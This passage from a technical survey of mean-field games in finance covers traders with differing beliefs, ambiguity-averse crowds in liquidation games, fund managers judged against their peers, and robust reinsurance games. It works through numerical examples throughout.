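The paper's main statement of the formula, g₁ + g₂q̄, leaves out the factor 2k. The matrix g₂ determines how fast the groups unload their holdings, and depends only on time, costs, penalties and price impact. The groups' beliefs enter only through g₁. At the start of a short interval, a group's entry in g₁ equals its own drift estimate times the interval's length, plus a weighted average of all the groups' entries at the end of the interval. A pessimist therefore trades on both her own forecast and the effect of the optimists' buying on the price, even though she thinks they are wrong to buy. This is why the two groups' inventories often rise and fall together in the simulations.

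### Why traders drift towards their group

A trader in group i trades at her group's average rate plus a correction,

ν = ν̄_i + (h_i/2k)(q − q̄_i),

where h_i is a function of time that is never positive. If she holds more than her group's average, she sells faster or buys more slowly than the others, so her inventory moves towards the average. Many mean-field games build this in by fining players who stray from the crowd, but here there is no such fine.

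The explanation is in the equation for a single trader, 2kq″ = 2φq − λμ. Everyone in a group faces the same crowd and, in this version, has the same estimate of the drift. Subtracting the group's average equation from the trader's own cancels both, and leaves

2k(q − q̄)″ = 2φ(q − q̄).

This is the equation of the lone seller with a driftless price. A trader who starts with 20,000 shares more than her group's average therefore trades most of her position as the group does, and also sells the extra 20,000 as if she were alone. She sells them because she has no special reason to hold more than the average. With no penalties on inventory, h_i would be zero and the gap between her position and the average would never close. In the earlier simulation, where both groups have to finish with almost no shares, the gap halves in about 7% of the day for the more risk-averse group and 22% for the other.

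### From infinitely many traders to a finite number

Casgrain and Jaimungal prove that if N traders all follow the mean-field strategy, the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The most a trader can gain by deviating tends to zero as N grows, provided that each group's share of the population also converges. In the example of the rush, with 1,000 sellers, one trader's entire sale of 100,000 shares moves the price by only 0.04 cents.

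*Strategic Index Reconstitution* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) gives an explicit rate for a related game. The bound on the possible gain is proportional to the square of ε_n, where ε_n is 1/n plus the gap between the average belief among the n traders and the average belief in the infinite crowd. If that gap is negligible, having ten times as many traders makes the bound a hundred times smaller. The bound depends on the square of ε_n because a small departure from the best schedule causes a loss proportional to the square of that departure.

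### Computing the equilibrium

When groups disagree, g₁ rarely has a usable formula, because each entry is an expectation under a different measure. Casgrain and Jaimungal compute it by least-squares Monte Carlo:

1. Choose one measure and simulate many price paths under it. Along each path, record the groups' beliefs and the likelihood ratios between their models.
2. Start at the deadline, where g₁ is zero.
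3. Go back one time step. On every path, add up the estimated drift over the step and the weighted value of g₁ at the end of it, using the likelihood ratios to convert between measures.
4. Regress these sums on polynomials in the price, the beliefs and the likelihood ratios. The fitted polynomial approximates g₁ at this time, for any state of the market.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the start of the day.

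They tested the method on a case with a known answer, using 10,000 paths and 3,600 time steps, and the largest relative error was about 1.5%. The answer is known only when the groups agree, which makes all the likelihood ratios equal one, so the test does not check the part of the calculation that disagreement makes difficult.

*Learning Mean-Field Games through Mean-Field Actor-Critic Flow* (2025) offers a newer method that improves a strategy, an estimate of its value and the population's distribution together. The paper covers an execution game with the same coupling through average trading rates, but its traders are all alike.

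### Does disagreement move the price?

To measure the effect of disagreement, Casgrain and Jaimungal simulated two groups of 30 traders with identical preferences. The hidden level is $4.95 or $5.05 with equal probability and stays fixed, and the price starts at $5. One group gives the low level a probability of ½ + d and the other ½ − d, so the average belief at the start is always correct. Averaged over 10,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the price, its distance from what it would have been without the traders, and the amount of trading all rise as d rises towards ½. They conclude that more disagreement appears to increase volume and volatility, although they varied d for only one set of preferences and market parameters.

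People who disagree have more reason to trade, so trading increases. The effect on the price is less obvious, because the set-up is symmetric and the two groups' average trades cancel at the open.

Fiechtner and Blanchet find that differences in traders' beliefs can still cancel out. In their model, traders guess which stocks will join a share index, buy them in advance, and sell them to index funds, which have to buy the new members. If half the traders give a stock a 70% chance of joining and half give it 30%, the first half buys more than it would at 50% and the second half buys less by the same amount. Gross trading can rise, but net holdings and the price impact are the same as if everyone believed 50%. Before the announcement, the average inventory depends only on the average belief, and the gap between a trader's inventory and that average depends only on how far her belief is from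 the average belief.

Learning probably accounts for most of the difference between the two results. Fiechtner and Blanchet assume that no news about membership arrives before the announcement, so the average belief cannot change. Casgrain and Jaimungal's traders learn from every price. Suppose that the prices so far are nine times more probable under the high level. A crowd that began by giving the high level a 50% probability now gives it 90%. Optimists who began at 90% are now at 98.8% and pessimists who began at 10% are at 50%, so their average is only 74%. The two groups' trades no longer cancel as they did at the open, and each group also trades on how it expects the other's belief to change. This explains how disagreement can affect the price, but not why it should make the price more volatile, since a crowd whose average belief responds more slowly might well have made it less volatile.

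### Private signals

Traders may also differ because they have different information. Most work on execution games excludes this by assuming that all traders know each other's inventories and objectives. Campbell and Nutz make the same assumption in *Optimal Execution among N Traders with Transient Price Impact* (2025), and note that if inventories were hidden, each trader would also have to estimate her competitors' positions from the price. *Strategic Learning and Trading in Broker-Mediated Markets* (2024) models a broker and an informed trader who both infer what they cannot see, and is by its own account among the first studies to do this for both sides of a trade.

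A very large crowd can make the problem easier. In *A Mean Field Game between Informed Traders and a Broker*, Bergault and Sánchez-Betancourt (2024) give each trader a common signal and a private one. The broker fills the traders' orders and decides how much of the resulting position to pass on to the wider market. With infinitely many traders, the private signals average out, so the average trading rate depends on the common signal, the traders' average inventory and the broker's inventory, but not on any one trader's private signal. Each trader can therefore use her private signal without revealing it through the average trading rate. However, the private signals are closer to beliefs than to facts. Each trader evaluates her plan under her own measure, in which her signal is part of the drift, and the broker's measure contains none of the private signals.

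The opposite can happen when one informed agent faces a crowd without private information. *Weak equilibria of a mean-field market model under asymmetric information* (2025) shows that, in a special case, outsiders can work out the informed agent's strategy from the equilibrium price.

Bank and Sedrakjan (2025), in *How Much Should We Care About What Others Know?*, study investors who may receive a warning just before the price jumps, and who compare their final wealth with that of their peers. The investors do not move the price, and each acts on a warning at the moment of the jump, so nobody can learn from anyone else's trades. In the numerical examples, well-informed peers hurt an investor more than poorly informed peers help her. The harm is serious only if well-informed peers are common and their warnings are frequent and accurate. Yet she hardly changes her strategy in response, because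 she can do little about it except improve her own information.

### Learning within a model

Information can spread through a crowd in other ways. In *The microstructure of information through mean field learning interaction* (2026), people with different priors about a yes-or-no question watch a signal and decide when to stop. What the others have learned changes the signal's drift, so the crowd's learning must be self-consistent, as the average trading rate must be here. *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (2025) drops the requirement that people forecast the population's path correctly. They forecast prices with a parameter that differs from person to person and revise it by a fixed rule as prices arrive.

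The traders of Casgrain and Jaimungal are more sophisticated forecasters. They revise the probabilities inside their models as data arrive, but each group keeps its measure P_i regardless of the data. Suppose that the true level is $5.20, which no group considers possible, and that the price settles there. Prices near $5.20 are far more probable under a level of $5.05 than under $4.95, so both optimists and pessimists become almost certain of $5.05. At the speed of return in the simulations, they expect the price to fall at about 80 cents a day, so they sell short. When the price stays near $5.20, they become even more certain of $5.05.

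A trader who suspected that both levels might be wrong would take a smaller position. These traders don't suspect this, unless one reads their penalty φq² as ambiguity aversion, an interpretation Casgrain and Jaimungal mention. Their trades also used to cancel because they disagreed, but learning has removed that disagreement, so the whole crowd now makes the same mistake at once and its selling moves the price.

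## A large crowd of ambiguity-averse traders

Unlike the Bayesian crowd that became certain of $5.05, an ambiguity-averse trader protects herself against a wrong model by holding smaller positions. But she has to trade to reach a smaller position, and when thousands of others do the same, their trades move the price for everyone.

### The robust liquidation game

Take the crowd of sellers that Cardaliaguet and Lehalle studied, remove the dislike of inventory that they gave each trader, and let her doubt the drift instead. The equilibrium then takes four steps:

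1. Fix the crowd's average trading rate μ for every moment of the day. Under the reference model P, the price follows dS = λμ dt + σ dW.
2. Let Nature choose the worst drift for one trader who holds q shares. As for the lone seller, Nature shifts the drift by −ψσ²q, here to λμ − ψσ²q, which adds the running penalty φq² with φ = ψσ²/2.
3. Solve her problem. As in the Bayesian crowd, her best path satisfies 2kq″ = 2φq − λμ.
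4. Require consistency. Averaging over all traders and setting μ = q̄′, where q̄ is the average inventory, gives 2kq̄″ + λq̄′ − 2φq̄ = 0.

Cardaliaguet and Lehalle had the same equation, with φ as a given dislike of inventory. So, as with a single trader, we can't tell from a crowd's trades whether it is averse to ambiguity or simply dislikes holding inventory. *Optimal Execution and Macroscopic Market Making* (2025) puts this kind of penalty in each trader's objective in a game among N traders, and notes that it can also represent an agent who allows for model uncertainty.

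In this game, the fourth step can average inventory under either the reference model or the worst-case model. The traders' schedules do not respond to the random part of the price, so the average inventory is the same under every model.

If everyone finishes the day with no shares, the solution is

q̄(t) = q₀ e^(−λt/4k) sinh(θ(T − t))/sinh(θT), with θ = √(φ/k + λ²/16k²),

where q₀ is the average inventory at the start. Setting λ to zero gives back the schedule of the lone seller. The crowd adds the exponential factor, which makes everyone sell earlier, and raises θ a little.

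### Crowding and caution

In a numerical example, k is still one dollar per million shares a day, σ is still $1, and the average trader has 100,000 shares to sell in one day. λ is two dollars per million shares, so the crowd's selling lowers the price by 20 cents over the day, half as much as the earlier crowd's did. If the aversion ψ is 0.000008, as it was for the most cautious lone seller, then k, λ and φ are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4.

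At midday the average trader has 38% of her shares left if ψ is zero for everyone, and 25% if everyone is ambiguity-averse. To separate the crowd's effect from that of a trader's own ambiguity aversion, the table shows how many shares a single trader of either kind has left at midday in a crowd of either kind. She is too small to change the crowd's path.

| | No crowd | Crowd that trusts the model | Ambiguity-averse crowd |
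|---|---|---|---|
| Seller who trusts the model | 50,000 | 37,800 | 38,900 |
| Ambiguity-averse seller | 32,400 | 23,800 | 24,600 |

If she doubts the model, she holds about 14,000 fewer shares at midday, whichever crowd she trades in. Trading alongside a crowd lowers her midday holding by 8,000 to 12,000 shares, even if nobody else doubts the model. The other traders' ambiguity aversion hardly changes her schedule, and it leaves her with slightly more shares at midday. An ambiguity-averse crowd does more of its selling in the morning, so the price has fallen by 15 of the eventual 20 cents by midday, compared with 12 cents when the crowd trusts the model. A seller who trusts the model starts a little faster to get ahead of the crowd's morning sales, and then has less reason to hurry.

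Mixing the two kinds changes little. If half the crowd is ambiguity-averse and half is not, the two groups have 24,200 and 38,300 shares left at midday. (Cardaliaguet and Lehalle allow for such differences in φ, though their proof that exactly one equilibrium exists then needs λ to be small.)

The other traders' caution does cost her money. If the reference model is right, the average seller in a crowd that trusts it loses $20,800 compared with selling everything at the opening price. A seller who trusts the model but trades in the ambiguity-averse crowd loses $22,700, and the ambiguity-averse sellers around her lose $24,000 each. Ambiguity aversion therefore costs each of those sellers about $3,200, of which $1,900 comes from other traders' caution and $1,300 from their own.

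If the price has a hidden downward drift on top of the crowd's impact, caution benefits a single seller once that drift exceeds about 14 cents a day, but it benefits the crowd as a whole only above 35 cents. At 25 cents a day, each seller does better by being cautious whether or not the others are, yet all of them would do better if none were. A lone seller bears the full cost of insuring herself against a bad model, but in a crowd each seller's insurance also makes the price fall earlier for everyone else.

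### Opposite worst cases

The worst drift, λμ − ψσ²q, depends on the trader's own inventory. A trader who holds shares fears a fall in the price, and one who is short fears a rise. Suppose that the ambiguity-averse crowd also contains a few traders with no order and a few who must buy 100,000 shares. At midday the crowd's selling lowers the price at 16 cents a day, and everyone's reference model contains this figure. They plan for different drifts all the same:

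| Order at the start | Midday holding, if all trust the model | Midday holding, if all are ambiguity-averse | Drift the ambiguity-averse trader plans for at midday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 100,000 | 37,800 | 24,600 | −35 cents a day |
| None | −12,200 | −7,800 | −9 cents a day |
| Buy 100,000 | −62,200 | −40,200 | +17 cents a day |

Like everyone under P, the buyer expects the price to fall, but she plans as though it were rising, because a rise would hurt her. She therefore gives up part of the gain from waiting for the sellers to push the price down. The trader with no order still sells short in the morning to profit from the crowd's selling, but she takes a smaller position than she would without doubts, because she fears a rise once she is short.

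These traders share one reference model, but the ones who own the most shares act on the lowest forecast. An outsider who inferred beliefs from their trades might mistake them for the optimists and pessimists of Casgrain and Jaimungal, who had different reference models and whose estimates moved closer together as they learned. More data would not make the traders here agree unless it also lowered their ψ. Their apparent disagreement goes away only as they complete their orders.

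The effect is clearest in a balanced crowd, where half the traders must sell 100,000 shares and half must buy 100,000. Their average trading rate is zero, so the price has no drift under P. When ψ is zero, everyone trades evenly through the day. When ψ is 0.000008, the sellers initially fear a fall of 80 cents a day, the buyers initially fear a rise of 80 cents a day, and both sides rush. Like the lone seller, each trader pays about $1,890 extra in temporary impact. The price cannot end the day both higher and lower than it started, so at least half the traders pay for protection against a move that does not happen.

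This means that no single model of the price describes what the crowd is guarding against, although each trader is still reasonable, because she has only her own order to protect. An adversary who had to choose one drift for everybody could not lower the balanced crowd's total profit, because the buyers would gain whatever the sellers lost.

The model also assumes that a trader knows exactly how thousands of strangers will trade but is unsure of the drift. This is less odd than it may seem, because Nature can shift the whole drift, including the part that comes from the crowd. With λ at two dollars per million shares, a shift of 80 cents a day has the same effect on the price as the average trader selling 400,000 more shares a day than she expected. Her doubt about the price can therefore equally be doubt about the other traders.

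### Where the method came from

Control engineers had been building the general theory for some years, mostly with applications other than trading in mind. Tembine, Zhu and Başar (2012), in *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games*, gave each player the cost

δ ln E[exp(C/δ)],

where C is her total running and final cost and δ is a positive number. By the entropy formula, with the signs turned round for costs instead of profits, this equals the highest value that Nature can reach for E^Q[C] − δH(Q|P). A risk-sensitive player with index δ is therefore an ambiguity-averse one with ψ = 1/δ. Their examples of the underlying dynamics include flocks of birds and the heating of buildings.

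Tembine and colleagues show that the exponential adds one quadratic term to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. With a single state x, noise of constant size σ and value function V, it is

½ψσ²(∂V/∂x)².

The term comes from nature's optimization. When nature pushes the state at rate h, it raises the player's cost by h ∂V/∂x but incurs a penalty of h²/(2ψσ²). The largest net gain nature can achieve is ½ψσ²(∂V/∂x)². In the liquidation game the relevant state is the price, and a one-dollar rise in the price is worth q dollars to a trader who holds q shares. The term is then ½ψσ²q², which is the charge φq² again.

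The same formula connects risk-sensitive games to games without noise. Ordinary noise enters the equation through ½σ² ∂²V/∂x². If σ shrinks to zero while ψ grows so that ψσ² stays fixed, this term disappears but the quadratic term remains, and the player plays a deterministic game against an adversary. *Large-scale games in large-scale systems* (2011) points to this link and relates risk-sensitive games to H∞ control, a method for designing machines that still perform tolerably under the worst disturbance.

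As in other mean-field games, an equilibrium may not exist. Tembine and colleagues give a simple example of this and a condition under which there is at most one smooth solution. For players who act in discrete time and discount future costs, *Discrete-time Risk-sensitive Mean-field Games* (2018) proves that equilibria exist for a general class of models and that the equilibrium strategies are nearly optimal in large finite populations.

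A second line of work includes the adversary in the game from the start. *On the Solvability of Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (2014) defines a robust mean-field equilibrium in which each player responds to a guessed population mean under the worst disturbance, and the resulting mean must match the guess. Bauso, Tembine and Başar gave a general treatment in *Robust mean field games* (2016).

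*Crowd-averse robust mean-field games*, by Bauso, Mylvaganam and Astolfi, includes a financial example. A player's state is the value of her portfolio, which she wants to spend by the end of the game. An adversary disturbs the state by ζ and incurs a penalty of ½γ²ζ², where γ² sets the size of the penalty and does not measure risk aversion. A regulator taxes consumption when the population's average rate of consumption is above a target.

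This penalty would be equivalent to relative entropy if the noise had a constant size, but in Bauso and colleagues' model the noise is proportional to the state. When the portfolio is nearly empty there is almost no noise, so any given disturbance would be easy to detect in the data and its relative entropy would be very large. The adversary's penalty is still only ½γ²ζ². They are therefore modelling a force that acts on the player rather than doubt about which probability model generated the data. Such a force may suit the "irrational behaviors" of other players that they mention.

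Their crowd also behaves differently from the sellers above. Acting costs more when others are acting, so players prefer to act at different times, and activity spreads out. Trading would likewise cost more when others are trading if temporary impact depended on everyone's trading speed, as it does in *Optimal Execution and Macroscopic Market Making*. Permanent impact has the opposite effect on timing, because each seller wants to sell before the others. So a crowd's response to caution depends a good deal on which kind of impact connects its members.

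To find their equilibrium, Bauso and colleagues give each player an internal model of how the population's mean will move, and add that mean to the state she controls. A single matrix equation then gives her strategy. They defend this heuristic by arguing that real players have limited computing power. The method works only as well as the internal model.

Başar (2017) lectured on both kinds of game in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Mean Field Games*. In the linear-quadratic case, which he solved with Jun Moon, players use the same rule in both games, but the populations move differently because the disturbance affects the population in the robust game.

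It also matters whether traders share one disturbance or each face their own. In *Robust Mean Field Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games with Unknown L²-Disturbance* (Huang and Huang, 2017), one unknown drift affects every player, and each player treats it as adversarial. This is closer to a market than separate disturbances would be, because all traders in a market face the same price. Oddly, though, buyers and sellers in the balanced crowd prepare for opposite values of the same drift.

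Xuancheng Huang and Sebastian Jaimungal introduced the term "ambiguity aversion" to this field in 2017 with two working papers, *Mean-Field Games and Ambiguity Aversion* and *Robust Stochastic Games and Systemic Risk*. Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at some banks spreads through the whole financial system. Casgrain and Jaimungal cite the first paper in their work on traders with partial information.

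A later thesis on lending between banks, Ren (2023), models banks with exponential utility and finds that when all of them are equally risk-averse, individual defaults become less likely and systemic risk falls. By the entropy formula, ambiguity-averse banks with the same objective would behave just as these risk-averse ones do. In the liquidation game, by contrast, shared caution made the price fall sooner. Caution seems to make a system more stable when it leads people to take smaller risks, but less stable when they already hold the risk and must sell to get rid of it.

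### Recent theory

Much of the work from 2026 is about when robust games have solutions. In *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty*, Delarue and Lavigne (2026) study a game in which Nature distorts the reference model, subject to an entropy penalty, and the population follows the distorted law. They prove that an equilibrium exists, give a condition under which it is unique, and describe two classes of N-player games for which it is an ε-Nash equilibrium. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) and Wang's *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) consider players who doubt the transition probabilities between states and guard against the worst ones in a given set.

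A companion paper by Delarue and Lavigne, *Robust mean field control: stochastic maximum principle and variational mean field games* (2026), starts with a central planner who faces Nature, then turns to variational games, whose equilibrium also solves a single minimisation problem. They prove existence and uniqueness for a class of these games in which the interaction between players is ambiguous.

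The liquidation game has a variational form too, and it explains the waste in the crowd's behaviour. The equilibrium path of q̄ is the one that minimises the total over the day of

e^(λt/2k) (kν² + φq²), with ν = q′.

Without the exponential weight, this is the problem of the lone ambiguity-averse seller. A planner who acted for the whole crowd and shared its doubts would also leave the weight out, because permanent impact costs the crowd the same on any schedule. Under this planner, the average seller would have 32,400 shares left at midday instead of 24,600. In the example, the weight at the close is e, or about 2.7, times the weight at the opening. The crowd therefore sells more in the morning, like a planner who treats a dollar of cost in the last minute as about 2.7 times as bad as a dollar in the first.

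In this game the average inventory always falls fastest at the opening, then more and more slowly. Liao and colleagues find that this shape can change for a single large investor whose child orders also move the price and whose impact fades with time. In their simulations, the best trading path is no longer convex, and she trades most near the start and the deadline, especially when trading is expensive.

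### One large trader and many small ones

So far, no single trader in the crowd has been big enough to matter. Real markets often have one fund with a very large order and many fast traders who notice it. *Mean-Field Game Strategies for a Major-Minor Agent Optimal Execution Problem* (Jaimungal, 2015) models this situation in what Jaimungal described as the first mean-field game of execution. A "major" agent liquidates a large holding, and many "minor" agents, the high-frequency traders, detect her selling and trade along with her.

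The large trader's influence does not shrink as the number of small traders grows, so the small traders must respond to her as well as to their own average, and she must account for how they respond. Huang, Jaimungal and Nourian (2019), in *Mean-Field Game Strategies for Optimal Execution*, add noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and let all three types have permanent impact. They reduce the problem to a fixed point that involves no randomness, and obtain strategies that each trader can carry out without observing all the others. With N high-frequency traders, the strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, and ε goes to zero as N grows.

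Other papers model different kinds of traders. In *A mean-field game of market-making against strategic traders* (2022), the large player is a market maker and the small players are her customers. In *Mean Field Game of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading* (2024), the high-frequency traders differ in how much they dislike holding inventory, and they and the large trader affect each other through their inventories as well as their trading speeds. If that dislike comes from doubt about the drift, the high-frequency traders differ in ψ.

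Liu (2025), in *Essays on Mean Field Games*, studies risk-sensitive games with a major agent. The entropy formula turns these into games of ambiguity aversion. One way to solve such a game is to find a change of probability measure under which a risk-sensitive player acts as if she were risk-neutral. Her best rule is then linear and easy to find, but one must still check that it is optimal under the original measure.

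In a simple example, ambiguity aversion leads the anticipators to take smaller short positions. Suppose, for simplicity, that the large trader sells evenly through the day whatever the others do, and that her selling lowers the price by 20 cents. The small traders begin and end the day with no shares, and k, λ and σ are as before. If they trust their model, the average small trader is short 12,200 shares at midday. By selling before the large trader and buying back later, they reduce the average price she gets by about 1.6 cents a share. With ψ at 0.000008, they fear a price rise once they are short, so their average short position at midday is 8,700 shares, and they cost her about 1.2 cents a share.

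The large seller does nearly half a cent a share better when the small traders doubt their model, whereas in the crowd of sellers, other people's doubts made a seller worse off. The effects differ because of what the others hold at the opening. If each small trader also began the day with 100,000 shares to sell, her doubts would make her sell them sooner, and the large seller would do about 1.4 cents a share worse than if the small traders trusted their model.

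## Funds that are judged against their peers

Sellers in the liquidation game affect one another because their orders move the price. Fund managers can also affect one another without moving prices, because clients and employers compare them. Evans, Gómez and colleagues (2021) found that for 71% of the mutual fund managers in their data, pay depends at least partly on a peer benchmark, an index of similar funds. Such a manager can have a bad year even when her fund makes money, if the other funds make more.

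### Competition without doubt

Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2017), in *Mean Field and N-Agent Games for Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Criteria*, solved what appears to be the first mean-field game of portfolio choice. In a simple case, many identical funds start with $100 million each, and every manager divides her fund between cash and the same stock. As in the earlier examples, the stock earns m = 5% a year more than cash, with a volatility σ of 20%. A manager's utility at the end is

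−exp(−γ(X − θX̄)),

where X is her fund's wealth, X̄ is the average wealth of all the funds, and θ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much she cares about the comparison. Money is in units of $100 million, and γ is 3. The equilibrium takes four steps:

1. Guess that the average fund holds an amount π̄ in stock.
2. If a manager holds π, her relative wealth X − θX̄ changes by (π − θπ̄)(m dt + σ dW) over a short interval. This is how the wealth of an investor without rivals would change if she held b = π − θπ̄.
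3. That investor's best holding is b = m/(γσ²), so the manager's is π = m/(γσ²) + θπ̄.
4. The funds are identical, so π must equal π̄. This gives π̄ = m/(γσ²(1 − θ)).

Without rivals, a manager holds $42 million of stock. With θ = 0.5, she wants $42 million plus half of what the others hold. If they held $42 million, she would want $63 million, and if they held $63 million, she would want $73 million. These amounts converge to $83 million.

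Every fund now takes twice the risk, and none outperforms the others. For a client who has the same risk aversion of 3 but doesn't care how other funds do, a holding of $42 million is worth as much as a sure gain of about $1 million a year. A holding of $83 million is worth nothing to her, because its risk offsets all of its extra return.

If θ is 1 for everyone, each manager wants $42 million more than the average, and there is no equilibrium. Managers who ignore their rivals hold $42 million whatever the others do. If half of the managers ignore their rivals and the other half have θ = 0.5, the second half hold $69 million. With a single stock, the same formula is exact for any number of funds, so assuming infinitely many funds is only a convenience here. Lacker and Zariphopoulou looked for equilibria in which holdings stay constant and left open whether there are others.

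Competition affects holdings only through risks that the funds share. Suppose each fund specialises in a different stock, with the same return and volatility as before, and half of each stock's variance comes from a common shock while the other half is specific to that stock. At θ = 0.5, each fund holds $56 million of its stock. Without the common shock it would hold $42 million, because matching the others' holdings would not protect a manager from falling behind them.

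The result also depends on the utility function. With power utility, Lacker and Zariphopoulou let managers compare themselves with the geometric average of wealth, and the holding becomes a fraction of the fund. For identical funds with one stock, each manager invests as if her risk aversion were γ(1 − θ) + θ, which lies between γ and 1. Competition therefore leads cautious managers (γ > 1) to take more risk and bold ones (γ < 1) to take less. With θ = 0.5, it raises the holding from 42% to 62.5% at γ = 3 and lowers it from 250% to 167% at γ = 0.5.

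### Adding doubt about the stock

Return to exponential utility, and let Nature lower the stock's excess return from m to m − d. The lower return affects every fund, so a manager's relative wealth now earns b(m − d). The penalty has to be scaled, as it did for Maenhout's investor, and here the price of a unit of entropy is 1/ψ times the marginal value of money to the manager. The calculation is then the same as his, with b in place of π. Nature chooses d = ψσ²b, the manager chooses b = m/((γ + ψ)σ²), and the equilibrium holding is

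π̄ = m/((γ + ψ)σ²(1 − θ)).

The table gives the amount of stock each fund holds, in millions of dollars:

| | No rivals (θ = 0) | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 0 | 42 | 83 | 208 |
| ψ = 2 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| ψ = 3 | 21 | 42 | 104 |

At θ = 0.5 and ψ = 2, each manager holds $50 million of the stock, but her position relative to her peers is only $25 million, exactly what a doubtful manager without rivals would hold. If the stock does badly, she loses on all $50 million, but half of the loss doesn't trouble her because the other funds lose too. A bad outcome therefore hurts her only through the $25 million, so she plans for a return of 3%, as she would without rivals.

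A manager who holds too little stock fears instead that the stock will do well. If her fund were entirely in cash while the others held $50 million of stock, her relative position would be minus $25 million, and her worst case would be a stock that earned 7%. Her doubts about the stock stop mattering if she holds θ times the average, whereas an investor without rivals can achieve the same by owning none.

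Under maxmin, some managers would do that. With the earlier interval from −1% to 11%, a manager chooses b = 0. If all managers do this and θ = 1, each copies the average holding, whatever it is, so any common holding is an equilibrium.

With the entropy penalty, doubt reduces the funds' stock holdings and competition increases them. The two effects cancel when ψ = γθ/(1 − θ), which is 3 in the middle column of the table. An outsider who sees funds holding $42 million of stock therefore cannot tell whether their managers have neither rivals nor doubts, or have both. If the reference model is right, the client described above also gains from her manager's doubts. At ψ = 2 the fund's stock is again worth about $1 million a year to her, compared with nothing when the managers trust their model.

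In this example, rivals' doubts about the model affect a manager's holding as much as her own do. She holds $67 million whether she trusts the model and her rivals have ψ = 2, or she has ψ = 2 and they trust the model. In the liquidation game, by contrast, other traders' ambiguity aversion hardly changed a seller's schedule.

### Testing the rule without scaling

Pan's working paper on benchmarking and market regimes gives funds an effective risk tolerance in a lemma stated with an unscaled entropy penalty. With exponential utility, the rule that replaces γ by γ + ψ fails under such a penalty. By the entropy formula, a manager with utility U and a penalty of H(Q|P)/ψ ranks strategies like one who trusts P and has the utility function −exp(−ψU). The risk aversion of that function is γ + ψU′, where U′ is her marginal utility. If R is her relative wealth and U = −exp(−γR)/γ, this comes to

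γ + ψ exp(−γR).

It equals γ + ψ only when R is zero. Take θ = 0.5, ψ = 2 and an average fund worth $100 million. Just before the end of the period, a manager with $100 million has an effective risk aversion of 3.4. With $50 million it is 5, and with $20 million it is 7.9. She would sell stock as she fell behind, so a constant holding can't be her best plan. (As for the earlier investor with exponential utility, any constant relative position other than zero is in fact worth minus infinity to her.)

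The rule does hold if the coefficient on the entropy penalty is proportional to the marginal value of money, as in the derivation above. For exponential utility, this is equivalent to the coefficient being proportional to the value function. The rule also holds with a constant coefficient if the manager has an objective measured in money, such as a mean minus a multiple of the variance.

### Two insurers

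Robust games of this kind first appeared in insurance. An insurer can pay a reinsurer to take over a share of its claims, which lowers both its risk and its expected profit. Pun and Wong (2016), in *Robust Non-Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Reinsurance Game*, studied two insurers who each have exponential utility over their own wealth minus a multiple θ of the other's. Unless a limit binds, the share of claims that insurer 1 keeps is

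q₁ = s₁/(1 + ξ₁) + ρθ₁(v₂/v₁)q₂,

where s₁ is the share she would keep with no rival and no doubts, v₁ and v₂ are the volatilities of the two insurers' claims, and ρ is the correlation between them. Pun and Wong scale the penalty by the insurer's risk tolerance, so their ambiguity aversion ξ is a pure number and ψ = γξ.

In their numerical example, ρ is 0.2, and the second insurer gives her rival's wealth a weight of 0.5. If neither insurer has doubts, she keeps 47% of her claims under the formula. If only she has doubts, with ξ = 1, she keeps 31%. If only her rival does, she keeps 40%, even though her own business and her confidence in it are unchanged.

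She follows her rival because a bad year for her tends to be a bad year for him too, which reduces her relative loss. When he buys more reinsurance, he loses less in those years and her relative loss grows, so she buys more as well. If ρ is −0.2, his good years tend to coincide with her bad ones, which increases her relative loss. His reinsurance then reduces her risk, and the share she keeps rises from 19% to 26%. "Herding" therefore results from positively correlated risks and not from competition alone.

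Pun and Wong also let an insurer doubt her model of the part of her rival's claims that is unrelated to her own. This doubt lowers the value she places on her position but does not change her decisions, because reinsuring her own claims would not offset that risk. Pun and Wong infer that better methods of predicting crises would reduce ambiguity aversion and therefore the whole industry's demand for reinsurance.

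### Many insurers and random volatility

The American market had 5,978 domestic insurers at the end of 2021, so two is a small number. Guan, Liang and Xia (2024), in *Many-Insurer Robust Games of Reinsurance and Investment Under Model Uncertainty*, extended the game to n insurers and then to infinitely many. Their insurers buy reinsurance and also invest in a stock whose volatility is

a√Z + b/√Z,

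where a and b are constants and Z is a random process that keeps returning to its average. The formula combines two standard models of volatility, which correspond to b = 0 and a = 0. An insurer can have a different degree of doubt about each of four risks: the stock, its volatility, the claims shocks that all insurers share, and the shocks that are specific to one insurer.

The amount an insurer invests in the stock has four parts. The first is the robust version of Merton's holding, with γ + ψ in place of γ. The second is a hedge against changes in volatility. The other two are θ/(1 − θ̄) times the population averages of the first two, where θ̄ is the average of θ, so each insurer responds to her peers' hedging as well as to their ordinary investments. If θ̄ is 1, there is again no equilibrium.

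Guan and colleagues use volatility estimates based on the S&P 500 and the VIX index from 2010 to 2019, and choose θ = 0.7 for each of two insurers. Putting these figures into their rule for the first insurer, five years before the end, divides her holding roughly as follows:

| | On her own account | Because of her peers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investment | 26% | 62% |
| Hedge against volatility | 3% | 8% |

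The hedge increases her holding of the stock because Z tends to rise when the stock falls. In this model, a higher Z brings a better return for the risk, so better prospects partly offset her loss on the stock.

These insurers strongly doubt the reference model. The first has a risk aversion of 1.5 and an ambiguity aversion of 5 towards the stock. When Z is at its average, the reference model gives the stock an excess return of about 9.4% a year, but she plans for about 2.2%. As with the identical funds, her worst case for the stock does not depend on what her peers do. Her worst case for the shared claims shocks does depend on them, because Nature can exploit only the difference between her exposure and θ times the average exposure.

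Guan and colleagues emphasise a herd effect, in which insurers imitate one another and their strategies converge. The rule supports the imitation. If the first insurer's ambiguity aversion towards the stock doubles from 5 to 10, her own holding falls by 28% and her rival's by 15%. But for two insurers with the same θ, the gap between their holdings shrinks only as a percentage. It stays the same in money, because the comparison with peers adds the same amount to both holdings.

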